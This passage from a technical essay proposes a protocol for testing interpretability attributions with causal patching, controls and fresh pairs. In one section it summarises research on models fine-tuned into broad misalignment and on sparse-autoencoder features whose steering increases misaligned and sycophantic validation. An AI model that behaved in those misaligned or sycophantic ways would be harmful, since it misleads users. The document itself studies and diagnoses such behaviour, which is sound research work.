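A claim based on one pair can therefore be right at one level of detail and wrong at another. "This head copies the remaining name" holds for both orders, but "this head finds the second name in a pair" holds for only one, and a search that used only that order would not reveal the difference. Franco and colleagues propose studying prompts by family, with one typical circuit to represent each family. In GPT-2 small, a claim about a component could reasonably cover a family once other pairs from that family show the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, even prompts with the same wording had circuits about as different as those of prompts picked at random, so a claim about a whole template could be too broad.

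## Checking a found pair with causal interventions

Nobody appears to have published a protocol for testing a pair that an optimiser found. The sequence proposed below borrows from published work on circuits, features and attribution scores. Getting from a score to a general claim takes four steps. The search supplies the first, exact patches test the second, different replacement values test the third, and new pairs test the fourth. Running the same search on random components then shows how large an effect a hard enough search can find for almost any target.

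An investigator makes many choices and could unintentionally keep adjusting them until the target passes. It is safer to write down the metric, the constraints on the pair, the number of starting points and the threshold for each test before the search begins. The investigator should also keep some sentences out of the search for use in the later tests. The effect on the found pair is calculated exactly, without sampling error, so it needs no significance test however many pairs were searched. Statistics matter when the investigator generalises to other pairs or compares the target with other components.

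### Exact patches in both directions

The second step tests the found pair by patching the target component, first in the clean run (noising) and then in the contrast run (denoising), and comparing each effect with the total difference in the metric between the two inputs. A quarter of that difference might be a reasonable threshold, provided the difference isn't close to zero.

| Noising | Denoising | Likely reading |
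|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The target carries much of the difference on this pair |
| Large | Small | The target is needed, but so are other components |
| Small | Large | The target is enough, but other components can replace it |
| Small | Small | The attribution score was mostly error |

Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes, can also work better one way than the other. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that return misaligned models to normal behaviour when amplified. Many of the best ones had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when suppressed.

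The next step is to patch the ten highest-scoring rivals in the target's layer and compare their exact effects with the target's to see whether it stands out. The comparison should also include a random sample of low-scoring components, since gradient scores can miss important ones. If a rival has a larger effect, the target still contributes on this pair, but the pair is a poor illustration of what the target in particular does. For a sparse autoencoder feature, patching the whole layer at the same position also helps show whether the rest of the layer cancels the feature's effect.

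A pass shows that replacing this activation changes the output on this pair. The replacement may still have created the effect.

### Other replacement values

To test the third step, one repeats the noising patch with the component's average activation over ordinary text, and then with its activations on perhaps 50 other sentences of the same kind. These replacements remove different information. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the calculation.

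An effect that appears only with zeros suggests that the component supplies something constant. An effect that appears with the found contrast, but not with the average or the other sentences, suggests that the contrast sentence inserts something that changes the output. This is expected if the target is a feature active only on the contrast sentence. In that case, one should swap the two sentences and repeat the test.

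The choice of replacement can reverse a verdict even when everything else stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness and on behaviour on new prompts. It measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output distribution matches the intact model's, and behaviour mostly by how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model. The paper calls it a recovery gap when the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaves worse on new prompts.

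The experiments covered four automatic discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. With replacement values from other prompts, ranking circuits by faithfulness put the worse one first in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method. With zeros as the replacement values, this happened in 37.6% to 44.1% of comparisons. Most of the mistakes with values from other prompts were small and lowered agreement by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Some mismatch between faithfulness and agreement is also natural, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different top answer.

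Geng and colleagues argue that the replaced signals disturb the parts of the circuit that remain. To test this, they took 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. This corrected the ranking on new prompts in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each case, so a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings. Patching one component disturbs far less than testing a whole circuit, but the later components still receive an unusual combination of inputs.

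One can check how unusual the patched state is by recording a later layer's activations on several thousand ordinary sentences. The patched state should be about as far from its nearest neighbours in this collection as the activations for other ordinary sentences are. A normal distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, so one can also list the later units that are active after the patch but inactive on both original inputs. If holding those units at zero removes most of the effect, the effect depends on a pathway that neither input normally uses.

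Finally, one repeats the patch while holding likely backup components at their clean values, as in the work on witnesses. If the effect grows, the backups had been compensating for the patch. If the effect appears only when the backups are held fixed, the claim should be that the component can perform the function and that the backups can take over when it is patched.

A target that passes all these tests probably contributes to the output on the clean sentence. There is still no reliable way to certify that a patched state is harmless, and the evidence so far covers only one sentence.

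### A written role and fresh pairs

To test the fourth step, the investigator writes down the role that the pair suggests and what it predicts for other inputs. More specific predictions are less likely to come true by accident. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses predictions about exact answers. Suppose the hypothesis is that a feature represents whether an addition needs a carried 1. If the investigator runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs one, but gives the feature its value from 30 + 47, which does not, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

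The score is the share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The best score was 65% for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B, and 100% for a simpler hypothesis about where the model represents the letter of its answer to multiple-choice science questions. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations in these tests, so a target isn't more likely to have a clean role just because it is one of these features.

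Many proposed tests check only part of the claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that guessed that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent planned to patch the block at the spam words, disable one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the block matters, but not whether it combines earlier words. Another agent guessed that a block detects the token "x", and its plan tests the whole claim. It planned to swap the block's activations between "x" and other tokens in both directions, and predicted that the output would change as if the token itself had changed.

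The fresh pairs should come from someone who has not seen the found pair, or from a language model that receives only the description of the role. They should vary the wording and the order of the relevant words. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set in which the indirect object sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public data. It is useful to include three kinds of pair:

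1. Pairs on which the role predicts an effect of a given sign.
2. Near misses, which change a similar number of words but leave the relevant property alone.
3. Pairs from unrelated tasks, where the effect should be small.

If the effect appears on all of 59 pairs drawn at random from the first kind, we can be 95% confident that it holds for at least 95% of pairs from the same source. The component may not play the same role on pairs from a different source.

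High averages can hide such failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for inputs on which published circuits behave least like the full model. For each of three tasks, it paired 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 contrast inputs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs on all one million pairs. For the indirect object circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become important in romantic contexts.

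The circuit for naming a later year was much closer to the model. Its divergence averaged 2.09 and reached at most 5.31, and its most likely answer was the same as the model's even in the ten worst cases. Some of the divergence in all three tasks may come from poorly matched clean and contrast inputs, which could differ in more than the names or numbers.

The same approach works for a single component. After fresh pairs confirm a role, one searches for natural pairs where the role predicts a large effect but patching produces little effect or one of the opposite sign. This is a pair search with the objective reversed. A pattern among the failures can improve the description of the role, for instance by restricting it to one order of names. If the search finds no failures, the role is more credible for the kinds of sentence the search covered.

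uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many samples one needs for a claim about bad cases. With 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with a probability of 95%. That gives a usable limit for all but the worst 1% of inputs.

### Removing the cause from the text

Patching changes the component while keeping the sentence fixed. One can instead rewrite the sentence to remove what the component supposedly responds to. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of intervention on classifiers that recognise AI-written text. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features that have written descriptions. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and averaging the change in the classifier's output.

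They took 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two datasets. For every active feature that contributed to a prediction, they gave a language model the feature's description and asked it to rewrite the document without the property described. If the descriptions are right and the rewrites change nothing else, each rewrite should change the output as much as setting the feature to zero does.

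On academic peer reviews, the two measures had rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.81 and agreed on the direction of the effect for 89% to 99% of features. On text from many domains, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.62, and the measures agreed on direction for 60% to 81% of features. The rewrites sometimes changed other features almost as much as the targeted ones. In one configuration on the mixed text, the targeted features moved by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the other features by 0.22. In the most precise configuration on peer reviews, the targeted features moved by 0.63 and the others by 0.07.

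A rewritten sentence is natural text, so it puts the model in an internal state it can reach in normal use, but it changes many components at once. A patch isolates the target component but may produce an unnatural state. If both lower the metric by similar amounts on the fresh pairs, the target's proposed role is more plausible than if only the patch does. Agreement is easier to achieve in these classifiers than in the middle of a language model, because setting one feature to zero doesn't affect the others in a weighted sum. Agreement also doesn't show that the target is the only component involved, since the rewrite may act through another one that responds to the same words.

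### The same search for 50 random components

The tests so far concern what the pair shows about the target. They leave open whether the search would have found something equally impressive for any component. To find out, one chooses 50 other components at random, runs the search for each with the same budget and constraints, and patches the best pair for each exactly. If k of the 50 have an exact effect at least as large as the target's, the p-value is

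p = (1 + k) / 51

If nothing distinguishes the target from the other 50 components, it has a 1/51 chance of ranking first, or about 0.02. If three of the others match or beat it, the p-value is 4/51, or about 0.08. At the speed of ADAPT, 51 searches would take a little over an hour on one GPU.

The random components should be of the same type and in the same layer as the target, and should activate about as often and as strongly. Otherwise, the target could have the largest effect just because it is closer to the output, or because many of the others almost never activate. The investigator also has to choose the target for some reason other than its search result. If the investigator screens 1,000 features and picks the one with the largest effect, that feature will rank first against 50 new ones about 95% of the time, even if both groups were drawn at random from the same pool.

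Testing several targets creates a milder form of the same problem. With 20 targets and a separate set of 50 controls for each, the chance that at least one target ranks first among its controls is about a third, even if none is special. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at a level of 0.05, each of the 20 targets would need a p-value of at most 0.0025. That requires at least 399 controls for each target, although targets in the same layer can share them. The correction also applies if the investigator tries several metrics or objectives and reports the best.

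In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to whole circuits. They draw 100 random circuits and test whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming a later year passed even against random circuits 90% the size of the full model.

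The two GPT-2 circuits did much worse on three stricter tests. The first is whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The second is whether the rest of the model, without the circuit, performs independently of the full model. The third is whether every connection in the circuit is necessary. For this test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the new connections, which gives a baseline for connections that presumably do nothing. The GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests, while two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models passed them all. About half of the connections in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

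Passing either of the first two strict tests means only that the test detected no difference or dependence, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference or dependence. They found that, with matched contrast inputs as replacements, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Damage from removal is therefore a poor measure of importance by itself.

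For a single component, ranking first of 51 shows that the search can produce an unusually large effect for it, but doesn't support any particular description of the component's role. If the target ranks in the middle, its effect on the found pair is still real, but the size of that effect isn't evidence that the target is special. A related comparison, borrowed from the detection of biased reference samples, ranks the found contrast against random contrasts that meet the same constraints, to show how unusual the pair is for this target.

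### Steering the features that attribution selects

The published study closest to this combination of screening and testing comes from OpenAI. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and which then misbehaved on other topics too. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one acceptable, that the model had written for the same prompt. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they estimated how much replacing its activation on the prompt with its average would hurt each completion:

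score = −(slope of the loss along the feature) × (activation − average activation)

The loss is lower when the model assigns the completion a higher probability. For each feature, they subtracted the score for the acceptable completion from the score for the misaligned one and averaged the difference over the pairs. They kept the 100 features with the largest average difference, out of the about two million that their autoencoders typically have.

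Both completions follow the same prompt, so a feature's activation on that prompt is the same for both, and only the gradients differ. The difference between the two attribution scores is therefore an ordinary attribution score, with the gap in loss between the completions as its metric and the feature's average activation as its baseline. This avoids a badly matched contrast sentence, but you cannot tell from the score which property of the prompt matters.

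In the second, causal stage, they steered the misaligned model away from each feature and a separate, aligned model towards it, then had GPT-5 grade the new completions. Many of the 100 features changed the behaviour by more than random features typically did. For comparison, they steered with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned and the aligned model. Fewer of those had an effect, and the average effect was smaller.

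A second experiment, using 148 pairs in which a model either did or did not inappropriately validate a user's beliefs, gave similar results. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It responds to heated political argument, and steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, which is strong evidence that it can influence both behaviours. A test on unrelated tasks is needed because either experiment alone could have led someone to name the feature after one behaviour.

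Steering shows what a feature can do at the chosen strength, but showing that the feature caused the original 35 completions would require patching it on those prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish a gradient, which finds what could produce a completion, from an attribution, which estimates what did. They recommend using completions that the model wrote itself. For a pair search, the equivalent is to base the metric on tokens that the model is likely to produce.

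### When an agent runs the tests

A language model agent could carry out much of this sequence, since it can write the role, the fresh pairs and the code. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which observes a component, proposes a role, and must then test the role with an intervention. If the result contradicts the role, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three. They tried HyVE on 84 small transformers with known mechanisms and a total of 163 components.

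The HyVE agent identified the task that the circuit performs in 83% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its model, 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% with GPT-5.4. Without the validation stage, these figures fell to 69%, 65% and 60%, so agents can often guess correctly without testing anything. Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified as many tasks as HyVE on a subset of 31 circuits when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

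The validation stage failed through both coding errors and weak test plans. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote weaker plans and succeeded in 93% of its attempts. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but a person still has to check that the test could have refuted the claim.

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The circuit has backup heads, and some of its components seem to hold the answer but have little effect when patched. Human raters judged eight of the descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct and none wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done best on the small transformers but did worst on Llama, with one description judged correct and seven wrong. It often mistook signs of the answer for causes of it.

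Grading such agents against published findings is difficult because the findings may be wrong or the agent may have memorised them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those of human experts. Some of the expert labels were doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled as attending to the previous token, but did so most strongly in only 42% of cases on 150 ordinary texts. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the indirect object circuit from memory, including the head numbers. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy hardly changed until the noise made up more than 70%, then fell sharply, so memory didn't fully explain its accuracy.

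They suggest a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A grouping of heads therefore scores higher when heads within a group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score measures only whether the groups are coherent, so a coherent group with a wrong description would still score well. An agent that tests a found pair should preferably work on a component without a published description, and its report should include failed experiments.

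### Practice on known mechanisms

The whole sequence can be tested on models whose mechanisms are known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such models, all small transformers. For most of them, a compiler first turns a short program into a transformer. Researchers then train a second, more realistic transformer so that certain components play the same roles as in the compiled one, and they penalize it during training if other components affect the output. One model instead performs a simplified version of the indirect object task and has 6 layers with 4 heads each.

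One could run the pair search on components inside and outside the known mechanism and apply all the tests to both. The share of outside components that pass estimates the false positive rate. A low rate would be encouraging but might not carry over to large language models, which have more components and less orderly mechanisms. A high rate would be hard to interpret, because the training penalises outside components only on the inputs it uses, and an outside component might have a real effect on strange text from an optimiser.

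Exact patching can rank connections badly, as one test showed. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for the indirect object task and measured how well each method ranks the true connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and a version with integrated gradients scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. But on the same task in GPT-2 small, exact patching gave the circuits that best matched the model across different sizes.

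Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result. Another possible reason is that effects measured separately need not add up. An exact effect is the right evidence for the second step, which is a claim about the result of one patch, but it can still be a poor guide to which components make up the mechanism. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which covers the later competition based on this benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from discarding components whose contributions were unstable. For a found pair, this favours giving more weight to an effect that is moderate on every fresh pair than to one that is very large on the found pair but erratic elsewhere.
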